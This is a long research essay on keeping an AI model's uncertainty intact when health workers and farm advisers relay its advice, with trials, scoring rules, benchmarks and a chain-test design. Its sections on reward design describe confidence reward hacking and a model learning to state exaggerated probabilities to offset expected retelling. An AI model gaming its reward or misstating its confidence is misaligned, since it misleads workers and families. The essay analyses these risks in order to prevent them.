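A worker may prefer to give a plain recommendation because she fears that admitting doubt will make people trust her less. The evidence suggests that expressing a specific, limited doubt reduces trust only slightly, if at all. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave more than 10,000 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a numerical range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. If this holds for health workers, a mother could doubt the diagnosis without doubting the worker, though reading official statistics is very different from hearing about your own child.

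In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, participants watched videos of a doctor who expressed more or less uncertainty. Some thought the doctor who used words such as "likely" was more honest, while a few thought that admitting doubt showed a lack of confidence. Some also expected patients to be more likely to follow advice about when to return if the doctor expressed uncertainty. These are viewers' opinions about an invented consultation, so they don't show what patients would do.

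General warnings about AI seem to harm trust more. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 people saw either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in the models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the effect was larger when the cards were about health. But they did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a model. Participants who knew more about AI gained confidence from the cards, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost it.

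The cards resemble the vague retelling, "these machines make mistakes", which lowers trust in good and bad answers alike. Even hedges on individual answers can do this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

There is less evidence about how trust changes when confident advice proves wrong. The same paper reports Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. A confident tone is therefore unlikely to preserve trust in an adviser whose mistakes are easy to see, but the finding doesn't show whether hedging would have reduced the loss of trust. None of this work followed farmers or patients after confident advice had failed them.

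How soon people notice a failure depends on the subject. If an agent presents a forecast as certain when it is right 70% of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in five seasons is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Every farmer will see the failure, and the agent is likely to lose their trust eventually. Mistakes about childhood illness are easier to miss. In the Congolese trial, about 90% of children with an unexplained fever were well a week later. If a health worker had hidden her doubt and told a mother that such a child had pneumonia, the mother would probably have seen the child recover and credited the medicine. The worker may then keep her good reputation and go on making the same mistake.

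### Turning doubt into something to watch for

A worker can say what would show that the first judgement was wrong, instead of saying how likely an illness is. Doctors call this safety-netting. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) defines it as information that helps patients or carers recognise when they need more medical help. The paper traces it to Roger Neighbour, who proposed that doctors ask themselves "what if?" during a consultation, including what if the diagnosis is wrong. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* describes a doctor who gave the parent of a five-year-old boy with an ear infection a prescription to use only if he was no better after two or three days.

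Telling a parent to go to the clinic if a feverish child stops drinking works because the parent will soon see whether this happens, which the worker can't know yet. Suppose that 10 of 100 feverish children will become seriously ill, and that 8 of those 10 will stop drinking, as will 4 of the other 90. When a child stops drinking, the chance of serious illness rises from 10% to 8 in 12, or 67%. The parent then goes to the clinic at the right moment without having heard either figure. But two of the seriously ill children keep drinking, and their parents may wait too long if they take the instruction to mean that a child who drinks is safe.

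A parent also has to recognise the sign. In *Navigating uncertain illness trajectories for young children with serious infectious illness*, a mother recalls a doctor telling her that her daughter could get worse before getting better, and that she should watch the girl's breathing. The girl got much worse, improved and got worse again, and her mother did not know what the "cut-off" was. Advice to watch for a child who stops drinking leaves a parent less to judge than advice to watch the child's breathing.

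The sign also has to appear while there is still time to act, which limits the method in farming. A false onset of the rains looks just like a real one until the dry spell begins, and by then the seed is in the ground. Advice such as "Wait until it has rained for five days" therefore can't rule out a false onset. "Keep back half your seed, and sow it if ten dry days kill the first crop" could work, but only for a farmer with enough seed to divide.

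### Do families get this advice, and remember it?

Doctors give this kind of advice often but not reliably. Edwards and colleagues found it in 60% of 96 recorded phone consultations in England. *Parental and physician's point-of-view towards antibiotic prescriptions and discharge conversations* reports it in 86% of 70 conversations with parents leaving a children's emergency department. These doctors gave it less often when they prescribed an antibiotic (69%) than when they did not (91%), perhaps because a prescription makes the plan seem complete. A health worker who hands over medicine for pneumonia might also leave it out.

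The advice can also be too general to use. In a small Pakistani study, *Evaluating implementation of "management of Possible Serious Bacterial Infection (PSBI)"*, health workers told 21 of 26 caretakers to bring a sick infant back if it got worse, but described the danger signs to only 8. Health workers in the same study averaged 97% on questions about counselling in invented cases. They seem to have known what to say but often did not say it, much like the people who left reliability out when they retold forecasts. By contrast, in *Primary Health Care Physicians' Adherence and Attitude*, Egyptian doctors following a childhood illness protocol explained when to return in all 105 observed consultations, though they may have been more careful because researchers were watching.

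Patients' memory of the advice is unreliable. In the English study, 38 of 55 patients who had received it said afterwards that they had, but so did 13 of 35 who had not. Patients were asked only whether the doctor had said what to do, so even a correct "yes" doesn't show that they remembered the sign. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* reports that between 41% and 78% of emergency department patients leave with gaps in their understanding. Instructions about when to return are among the worst understood, and most patients don't realise they have missed anything.

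In *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*, Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 studies and found that spoken advice and videos may improve parents' knowledge, while leaflets may not. But leaflets may reduce return visits and antibiotic prescribing. All the studies took place in rich countries and the evidence was mostly weak, but the finding on spoken advice and videos is encouraging for families who can't read.

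### Do they act on it?

The most relevant evidence comes from two trials in which community health workers advised families directly. Källander, Alfvén and colleagues reported the trial in Ethiopia, and Mullany, van Boetzelaer and colleagues reported the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both papers appeared in 2018 with the title *Universal versus conditional day 3 follow-up for children with non-severe unclassified fever*. Each trial enrolled more than 4,000 children under five who had a fever but no malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea or danger signs. Workers in some areas told every family to come back on day 3, while those in other areas told families to come back only if the child was still ill or got worse.

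| | Ethiopia, everyone returns | Ethiopia, only if still ill | Congo, everyone returns | Congo, only if still ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families that went back to the worker | 94.6% | 7.5% | 78.7% | 9.0% |
| Children ill on day 8 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 9.7% |

Children whose families had the conditional advice did about as well as those given a fixed visit. In Ethiopia, the result met the researchers' standard for showing that the advice was not much worse. In the Congo, it narrowly missed, because the data could not rule out a difference of up to 5.1 percentage points and the limit was 4. The large gap between the two Ethiopian groups is not good evidence that conditional advice is better. One health centre accounted for 78 of the 90 children who were still ill after a fixed visit, and only 3 of those 78 had a measurable fever.

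In the Congo, 98.8% of caregivers in the conditional group correctly reported the advice when visited on about day 8. They did much better than the English patients, although 57% of the mothers in this group could not read and another 30% read with difficulty. The instruction was short and concerned the one thing the caregivers were already watching. But the worker also attended the visit, so some caregivers may have given the answer they thought the worker wanted.

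It is less clear whether families followed the advice. Källander and colleagues describe adherence as high, but a low return rate could mean either that most children recovered or that mothers ignored the instruction. Of the 16 Ethiopian children in the conditional group who were ill on day 8, only 1 had gone back to the worker. Some may have fallen ill again after day 3, and the mothers, who knew a researcher would visit that week, may have waited for the visit. All 16 children were well a week later, and 62 other families did return because the child was still ill or worse. Workers had already ruled out danger signs, so the trials can't show that the same advice is safe for a child who probably has pneumonia.

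When the risk is higher, a follow-up visit on a set day may be worth the extra trips, since most families in both countries came when the worker gave them a day. A set day also leaves the family less to judge. In *Patients' and clinicians' views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice*, Swedish primary care clinicians seemed to prefer booking a follow-up, partly because safety-netting shifts responsibility to the patient. A health worker who lives in the village could instead visit the family at home on day 3.

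### Who decides how much risk to take?

Anyone who turns odds into advice also decides how much risk the end user will bear. Aitken and colleagues describe a farmer who can insure her crop against drought. If she buys insurance only when a forecast warns her, her average income falls slightly, from 90 to 89.7, but she is better off because she avoids the worst losses. An adviser who wanted to maximise average income would tell her not to buy it. The adviser's attitude to risk would then replace hers, although she is the one who would go hungry in a drought.

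A national protocol also makes this choice for people, but experts can examine its cut-offs, and a ministry can answer for them and change them. Nobody can do this for a cut-off that a health worker makes up during a home visit, or one implied by a chatbot's "you should". The health worker may also have an interest in the outcome, as ASHAs do with sterilisation.

Some decisions, such as choosing a contraceptive, need more than a recommendation. The contraceptive injection can cause irregular periods, and a woman needs to know this and roughly how often it happens. Whether she would accept them to avoid another pregnancy depends on her life and what she values, which no model or health worker can work out for her. Sterilisation is much harder to reverse, so the case for taking time over the odds is even stronger.

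When the right choice depends on circumstances that people can easily recognise, a worker can give advice for each case: "If you couldn't afford to buy seed again, wait. If you have other income, plant now." Each of the two invented farmers then gets the right answer without anyone having to pass on a probability. The ministry doesn't need to know each farmer's circumstances, because farmers can tell which advice applies to them. Somebody still has to decide which circumstances call for which advice, and none of these studies tested how accurately people pass such advice on.

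| Decision | What the end user most needs to hear | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a child's diarrhoea with rehydration salts | A recommendation | It is cheap and safe, and nearly everyone would choose it |
| Caring at home for an unexplained fever | What to watch for and where to go | New signs usually appear in time to act |
| Planting when the risk of a false onset is 30% | Advice for each circumstance, and the odds if they can reach the farmer intact | The best choice depends on what she can afford to lose |
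| Choosing an injection or sterilisation | The odds of the main effects | The best choice depends on what the woman values |

In the feverish girl's case, "7 chances in 10" matters more to the worker, who can count the breaths and follow the protocol, than to the mother, who needs the medicine and the instruction about drinking. But if the recommendation were to go straight to a clinic a day's journey away, the mother would need to hear the odds too. A family that has to borrow money for the trip might reasonably go at 7 in 10 and wait at 1 in 10, and the worker should not make that choice for them by leaving out the number.

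## How could a model be prompted or trained so that its uncertainty survives retelling?

A programme can prompt the model to word its answers differently, which changes what the worker sees. A developer could go further and train a model by rewarding it for what the end user comes to believe. The evidence for both is indirect, because the wording changes are based on research on other kinds of message, and existing training methods assume that the person who acts on an answer has read it.

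### A sentence for the mother

A chatbot normally writes for the person who asked, so the worker has to turn the answer into something she can say. A programme can instead tell the model to write one part for the worker, which mentions the missing breathing count, and a line or two for her to read aloud. For the feverish girl, those lines might be, "Of ten children with signs like hers, about seven have pneumonia and three have something else. Take her to the clinic if she stops drinking."

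A worker who reads this out doesn't have to remember the odds or decide whether to mention them. Sambasivan observed that printed pages lost less information than word of mouth, which gives the idea some support. But a worker who finds written Hindi difficult may not want to read aloud in front of a family, and one who translates the line into the local dialect is still retelling it.

The wording could still help a worker who speaks from memory. People who retold economic forecasts mostly dropped the speaker's confidence, which was separate from the forecast. Odds that are part of the claim, as in "about seven in ten have pneumonia", might survive better than a separate remark about confidence. A worker who forgets the figure may say "most children like her have pneumonia", which still leaves room for doubt. This is untested, and a worker could just as easily shorten the line to "she has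 pneumonia".

The model should write this line in the same step as the rest of its answer, because Belem and colleagues found that medical text sounded more certain each time it was rewritten.

The worker's part could also end with a reminder, such as "Tell the mother how sure this is." Reminders helped in the forecast experiments, but those were far more insistent than a single line, and none of these studies tested such a reminder with health workers. Workers who see the reminder under every answer will probably stop noticing it, so the model could add it only when the uncertainty affects what the family should do.

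### A reason instead of "maybe"

The mother learns little from a generic hedge about how likely an illness is. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. People also took it to mean a higher chance when the condition was more serious. For example, they thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, even when the two were equally common. Speakers also hedge to be polite, so a mother who hears "it may be pneumonia" could think the worker is sure and is softening bad news.

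"I can't be sure until someone counts her breaths" is harder to mistake for politeness than a generic hedge, and it tells the worker what to do next. It may also be easier to remember, though this too is untested. The instruction about drinking has better support, because Congolese caregivers remembered similar advice a week later.

Sometimes a model has no specific reason for doubt. Its training data may include little text about a disease, or the signs may fit two illnesses equally well. If a prompt requires a reason every time, the model may invent one, and the worker could waste time on a check that can't settle the question. The prompt should allow "these signs fit both illnesses equally well" as an answer.

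### Letting the phone speak

A worker could also keep the hedges by playing the answer aloud. A recording for a family should contain only the second part of the answer, address the mother directly and give the clinic warning early.

A family may treat the recorded voice as an authority, and an answer about contraception may be unsafe to play where a mother-in-law can hear it. None of these studies compared what families understood from a recorded health answer and from a worker's retelling.

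The line to read aloud seems the best of these changes to try first. It costs almost nothing, and it can include the odds, the reason for doubt and the instruction. A programme can also use it with a commercial model that it cannot retrain.

### Training a model for its reader

Unlike a prompt, training can address how readers actually interpret the model's words. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a model's text by the beliefs it produces in a reader.

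Suppose a reader has a question x, such as what illness a child has, and reads the model's text z about the child. The reader then assigns a probability to each possible answer, such as 70% to pneumonia and 30% to something else. Band and colleagues write these probabilities as f(x, z), where f stands for the reader. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these probabilities match how often each answer is true. A model that writes "7 in 10" therefore fails if its readers take the phrase to mean "certainly".

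In one study, researchers had a model write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merged these into one summary, which expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a music question and 5% named another, the summary would give the two answers roughly those probabilities of being correct. The researchers then trained the first model to write such summaries directly.

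The second step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, each gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The score was

reward = log f(x, z)ᵧ

where f(x, z)ᵧ is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer, y. If the child has pneumonia and the reader thought this 70% likely, the reward is log 0.7, or about −0.36. A reader who was 99% sure of pneumonia earns the model −0.01 if that is right, but −4.6 if it is wrong.

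This is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best score, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe. Here the forecaster is the reader, so the model does best when its text leads the reader to the true odds. Because human readers would have been too slow for training, Band and colleagues trained two other models to stand in for them, one to list the possible answers in a text and one to assign each a probability.

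The test used trivia questions and Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Human readers, told to ignore what they already knew, picked the right answer about 60% of the time with both the new method and a comparison model trained only to get facts right. But the average gap between readers' confidence and their accuracy was 12 percentage points with the new method and 40 with the comparison model.

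The method worked less well on biomedical questions, which the model was not trained on. With simulated readers, the gap fell from 62 points to 34, which is still far too large for medical advice.

The trained model's style would also be hard to retell. Its one-paragraph biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gives 75% confidence for one claim, 50% for another and 90% for a third, along with several statements about what the model is or isn't sure of. Someone reading the page can use all this, but a health worker could hardly repeat it from memory at the next house.

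### Rewards for a convincing answer and an honest number

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also trained models to take a listener into account. One model answered trivia questions. A second model, the listener, saw how each answer was phrased but not the answer itself, and decided whether to accept it. The training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected, and treated accepted wrong answers as the worst outcome. In a test with human listeners, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after the training and about as many right ones.

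The trained models hedged more when they were unsure, and sounded more authoritative or added details when they were right. This helps a reader judge an answer, but much of the signal is in the tone, which a worker replaces with her own when she explains the answer.

A simpler method is to have the model state a number and score the number itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted its Brier score:

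reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, for which lower is better. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and says 60%, it gets 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. Any other stated confidence would lower that average.

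On questions that required combining several documents, this cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 3, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones improved much less. Given one of each, it would have been more confident in the right answer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such answers can therefore be well calibrated and still give little indication of which ones to trust, even before anyone retells them.

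### How these rewards can go wrong

Giving calibration too much weight in the reward can favor answers that are sure to be wrong. Suppose a developer counts the Brier score twice. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence now earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 on average. If it instead gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it earns 0. The reward therefore favors the wrong answer, and a worker would get that answer, marked 0% confident, instead of the model's best guess.

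Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens on practical datasets. They also prove that the Brier version prevents it as long as its weight is no more than one, but that no weight is safe for a plain logarithmic score added to a point for correctness, because its penalties have no limit.

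Even a well-designed reward may fail to produce good calibration in practice. *BEARING* (2026) describes models trained to identify who was speaking in a meeting, using a reward that included a penalty for poor calibration. Several versions still claimed 100% confidence in every answer, and one of these was wrong 35.5% of the time. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. It starts with a stage that rewards only the earlier estimate, which makes the estimates vary enough for the rest of the training to improve them.

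Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on how models express uncertainty and found that most relied on prompting and on numerical confidence. There has been less work on expressing uncertainty through words and reasons, the forms an intermediary is most likely to pass on.

### Scoring what the end user hears

In relayed use, the mother never reads the text z. She hears a retelling of it, which can be written as r(z), and forms her beliefs from that. The natural extension of Band and colleagues' reward is therefore

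reward = log f(x, r(z))ᵧ

where f now stands for the mother. Each worker retells differently, so training would average the reward over many retellings. For farming advice that passes through an extension agent and then a lead farmer, the retelling happens twice, giving f(x, r₂(r₁(z))).

None of the methods above has a person retell the answer before it is scored. The closest is *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), which cuts a model's written reasoning short, passes the rest to several other models, and rewards the first model according to how well they match it. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) also uses a second model as the listener, but gives it the full reasoning with only the final answer removed. Both methods are meant to improve reasoning, but the first shows that developers can train a model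 based on how others interpret an incomplete message.

The new reward would favour different answers from the old one. A paragraph with a separate figure for every claim scores well when someone reads it directly, but badly if a worker repeats only one sentence of it. Training might lead a model to the formats suggested earlier, such as putting the odds inside the claim, or to better ones that nobody has thought of.

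The logarithmic reward needs a lower limit, though. If a worker says "she has pneumonia" and the mother believes her completely, the mother gives every other illness a probability of zero. If the child turns out to have something else, the reward is minus infinity, and that one case would outweigh all the others. A developer could set a floor for the reward or use the Brier score instead, whose penalty is never more than 1.

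### Calibrated but unable to tell the cases apart

The reward should not measure calibration alone, as an example with the Brier score shows. Suppose a model assesses equal numbers of two kinds of children, one with a 60% chance of pneumonia and the other with a 95% chance, and gives the correct figure for each. After retelling, every mother hears something like "probably" and believes the chance is 77.5%, the average of the two.

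If the true chance is p and the mother believes q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

| Children | True chance | Score if the mother hears the true chance | Score if she believes 77.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.271 |
| Second group | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.144 | 0.174 |

The mothers are perfectly calibrated on average, since 77.5% of their children do have pneumonia. But they can no longer tell the two groups apart, and the expected score rises from about 0.144 to 0.174. Suppose a family would borrow money for a trip to a distant clinic only if the chance of pneumonia were above 80%. Families in the second group would go if they had the true figures, but no family would go after the retelling.

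The retold advice would score perfectly on a test of calibration alone. Band and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their own measure, so they also checked that their model used a wide range of confidence levels. For relayed advice, the better target is a proper scoring rule applied to the end user's belief, because the score worsens when beliefs are too high or too low, and also when different cases sound alike.

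The score can also show how much a better format helps. If 10% of the difference between the groups survived retelling, roughly as in the main forecast experiment, the mothers' estimates would be 76% and 79%, and the score would be 0.169. If 61% survived, as with reminders, their estimates would be about 67% and 88%, and the score would be 0.148, recovering most of the loss. These figures only illustrate the method, because they assume that retelling shrinks differences in beliefs about a child's illness as much as it does for house prices.

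A programme could use this score without training a model. It could write several versions of a prompt, have workers retell the resulting answers, and keep the version whose listeners score best. It would need cases where the true answer is known, such as past patients with a confirmed diagnosis. The questions should also be ones that families face, so "Does she need to go to the clinic tonight?" may be a better test than "What disease does she have?"

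### Simulated workers don't forget like people

Training would need far more retellings than real workers could provide, so a developer would probably have a language model imitate the worker. But language models remember much better than people. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 Americans and nine models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model reached the test's maximum of twenty. Telling a model to act like a person with a limited memory made little difference on most of the tests.

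In a stricter method, Wang and colleagues made the model summarise what it had seen in four short notes, then answer from the notes alone. This brought its scores closer to people's, but it forgot different things. When it got a string of digits wrong, it often cut off the end, which people rarely did. In a separate test, the researchers used simulated readers to predict which of two texts people would remember better. The best simulated reader was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

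If the simulated worker remembers everything, a model can earn a high reward with a paragraph full of percentages. If the simulated worker always forgets the end of a message, the model will learn to put the caveat first, whether or not that helps real workers. The reward would rise in both cases, so developers could not tell from the training results that the simulated worker differs from real ones.

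Summaries by another model aren't a good substitute for retelling by people. The chains of models that Ghafouri and Ferrara studied dropped hedges much as people do, and telling the last model to write for a human reader restored almost nothing. But a model trained to prevent this loss of hedges would learn wording that survives retelling by Gemini, which may be quite different from the wording that survives retelling by an ASHA.

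Real human data made a large difference in a related problem. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write hints that help people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers and used them to build a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a hint. A model trained against this simulator helped new participants reach 63.7% accuracy, compared with 55.1% when the simulator had learned from a language model pretending to be human. The language model was too good at the task to stand in for people, judging 76.4% of the texts correctly while real people barely beat chance.

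For relayed use, this means recording real workers as they retell answers and training a simulator on the recordings. A simulator trained on the house price recordings might not transfer to this setting, though it would take less work. Wang and colleagues found that showing a model examples of human mistakes made it more lifelike on the same memory test but hardly more so on a different one.

Shu and colleagues needed four months to collect their data from visitors to a website. Recording health workers in Hindi or Kinyarwanda would take longer and require everyone's consent. Recordings of practice sessions would also miss some of what happens in a home. A worker with nothing at stake may repeat a doubt that she would leave out if a payment depended on the family's agreement. Only field tests can show how large that difference is.

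### Telling the worker a wrong number

Training with even an accurate simulator could lead a model to mislead the worker. Suppose, for the same two groups of children, that retelling always halves the distance between the stated chance and 77.5%. If the model's honest estimates are 60% and 95% and it states them, the mothers believe the chances are about 69% and 86%, and their expected Brier score is 0.151.

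The model can improve this score by exaggerating. If it tells the worker that the first child has a 42.5% chance of pneumonia, retelling raises this to 60%, which is the true figure, and the mother believes it. To correct for retelling with the second child, the model would have to give a chance of 112.5%, which is impossible, so it gives 100% and the mother believes 89%. The score improves to 0.146. Reinforcement learning on this score would teach the model to exaggerate in this way, even if no one intended it.

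Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested a simpler form of the idea with people who saw the advice directly. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), participants answered questions such as which period a painting came from, then saw advice that was right about 80% of the time. They changed their answers only about half the time when given the chance. The researchers modelled how people responded to the advice and used this to make it look more confident than it was, which improved people's final answers. They acknowledge that the method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

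However, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that people working with an AI got worse results when it was overconfident, because they relied on it too much, and when it was underconfident, because they relied on it too little. Exaggeration may help only when the developer knows exactly how listeners will distort the message.

The adjusted number is arguably honest. People judge a message partly by what the listener will understand, and a doctor may describe a small risk more forcefully to a patient who ignores small risks. If the worker were merely a channel that weakened every message, adjusting the number to compensate would deceive nobody.

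But the worker also believes the answer and acts on it herself. At 42.5% she might decide against a medicine that she would have given at 60%. If she shows her phone to a relative who can read, he sees the wrong number too. A careful worker who repeats the figure exactly, as a programme should encourage her to do, would do the most harm. And when the model presents pneumonia as certain, it will be wrong for one child in twenty. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in people who had hedged held up better.

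A reasonable rule is that an answer should be accurate for everyone who might read or hear it. The model may choose a memorable reason, repeat the odds, or put the warning first, because none of these gives the worker a false belief, but it must not change the number to compensate for how she might misremember it. Selective emphasis can also mislead, so a developer would have to check what workers believe after reading the answer as well as whether the figure is right.

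Training could score the worker's belief as well as the mother's. In the example, giving the two equal weight would move the model's statement about the first child from 42.5% to 56.5%, closer to the true 60% but still short of it. A stricter method would give no reward for an answer that leaves the worker with the wrong belief. Alternatively, the developer could calibrate the number separately and let training change only how the answer presents it.

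### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for their models' behavior, and both sets give reasons against using the adjusted number. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and not to deceive anyone it interacts with, including through selective framing of true statements. Claude interacts with the worker, so it shouldn't give the worker a false belief even if the mother ends up with a true one.

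The constitution also asks Claude not to deceive third parties, such as the mother, on a user's behalf. If a worker who is paid for sterilisations asks for a message saying that the operation has no risks, Claude should refuse to write it, though it could help her explain the real risks simply. The case is harder when a worker asks for an accurate answer and then leaves out the uncertainty when she passes it on, because the mother is misinformed even though Claude has deceived nobody.

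In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models not to mislead the user by making false statements or withholding information that would change the user's understanding. It also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. In relayed use, the "user" is the worker. If a model tells her that a child "probably" has pneumonia and is mistaken, it has given a hedged wrong answer. If she then tells the mother "it is pneumonia", the mother receives a confident wrong answer, even though the model followed its instructions.

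## How can relayed use be evaluated?

Health benchmarks score a model's written answers, so they don't measure what a mother understands after a health worker retells one. Measuring that requires a test in which workers retell the model's answers and listeners then say what they believe and would do. Graeber and colleagues ran this kind of test on economic forecasts, but nobody seems to have published one on a language model's health or farming advice.

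### How benchmarks score uncertainty

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with patients and professionals. For each one, doctors wrote criteria that a good answer should meet. *Medmarks* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria in all, and lists "responding under uncertainty" among the benchmark's seven themes. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score, which can't go below zero, is

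score = points earned ÷ total of the positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, tested their company's medical assistant this way. In one conversation, a user demanded a final cause for a headache and refused to give any more information. The assistant replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little, listed possible causes from dehydration to infection, and recommended seeing a professional. It earned all ten points, five for hedging and five for answering with that recommendation. The grade is sensible if the user reads the answer, but a health worker might shorten it to "it could be anything" when relaying it to a patient.

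The same method could grade a worker's retelling. Suppose a rubric for the feverish girl gives 5 points for making clear that pneumonia isn't certain, 5 for asking for a breathing count, and 10 for saying to go to the clinic if she stops drinking. The model's answer earns all 20. The flat retelling earns none, the vague one 5 and the trimmed one 15. A developer who grades only the model's answer would record a perfect score in all three cases.

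*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) awards only 2 points out of 5 for a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" and 3 for naming the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray. To get full marks, an answer must separate established, probable and unresolved conclusions and, where relevant, suggest a step that would reduce the doubt. According to the rubric, such a grade can't establish calibration, which requires predictions and outcomes for many cases. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses a simpler test, which measures whether models decline to answer multiple-choice medical questions when they are unsure.

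*IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models advised simulated patients who shared photographs of skin conditions. Two judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for safety, accuracy and handling of uncertainty. Clinicians checked a sample of the judges' safety and accuracy scores but not the uncertainty scores, which the researchers treated as a matter of style. GPT-5.2 scored highest on uncertainty (3.60) but second lowest on safety (3.05).

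One reason for low safety scores was conditional advice. When a patient had cancer, models often gave a reassuring explanation and suggested seeing a doctor only if the skin didn't improve in a week or two. A condition like this protects a child with a fever, because her mother will soon see whether she stops drinking, but it can harm someone with a slow-growing cancer. A test of relayed advice therefore has to check whether the condition was the right one, as well as whether the intermediary passed it on.

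OpenAI's HealthBench Professional focuses on clinicians and covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the ten leading models in its ranking all did best on the benchmark's patient communication tasks, with a median score of 69.1 out of 100, compared with 55.5 for clinical decisions. But clinicians asked the questions and no patient heard the answers, so the high scores don't show that patients would understand the answers.

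InclusionMed examined 388 candidate benchmarks and kept five, including one of its own. It dropped the original HealthBench because its scores no longer separated the models well enough. None of the five mainly tests how well models help patients and the public. InclusionMed could identify the country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Lalani and colleagues (2025) involve the people relayed advice is meant to reach. Community members and civil-society groups in India help decide which health questions to test and how to score the answers. Such a benchmark can reveal advice that makes no sense in a village, but it scores the model's answer, not a worker's account of it. None of these benchmarks measures what the person hearing that account understands.

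### Good answers don't guarantee good decisions

A model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to what even its direct user will conclude. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom invented medical cases. They asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, often an internet search. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models, and then had models play the patients.

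| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right action about as often as those with a model, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that relevant conditions were missed at two stages. Models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they received the full case. One cause was that people left out important details, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People's final answers then included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per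 conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. One participant trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident."

In relayed use, health workers would take the place of these participants, and the mothers would hear only what the workers picked. A trained worker who can examine the child should do better than a member of the public reading an invented case. But the trained health workers in Nigeria also had trouble picking out the model's useful suggestions.

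Scores on exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The models date from 2024, and current ones would do better on their own. But a better model still can't learn about a symptom that nobody mentions unless it asks, and it can't make a person choose the right item from a list.

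### A chain test, step by step

A chain test for health workers could adapt the forecast experiments as follows:

1. Researchers choose past cases with a confirmed outcome and change the details so that nobody can recognise the family.
2. They prepare four answers to each case, which differ in level (the child needs the clinic tonight, or can stay at home) and in reliability (the model is nearly sure, or is guessing). Everything else stays the same.
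3. Each worker receives one answer at random, in the form she normally uses, such as Hindi text or audio.
4. After a realistic delay, she explains it in the local language to a woman playing the mother, and the researchers record her.
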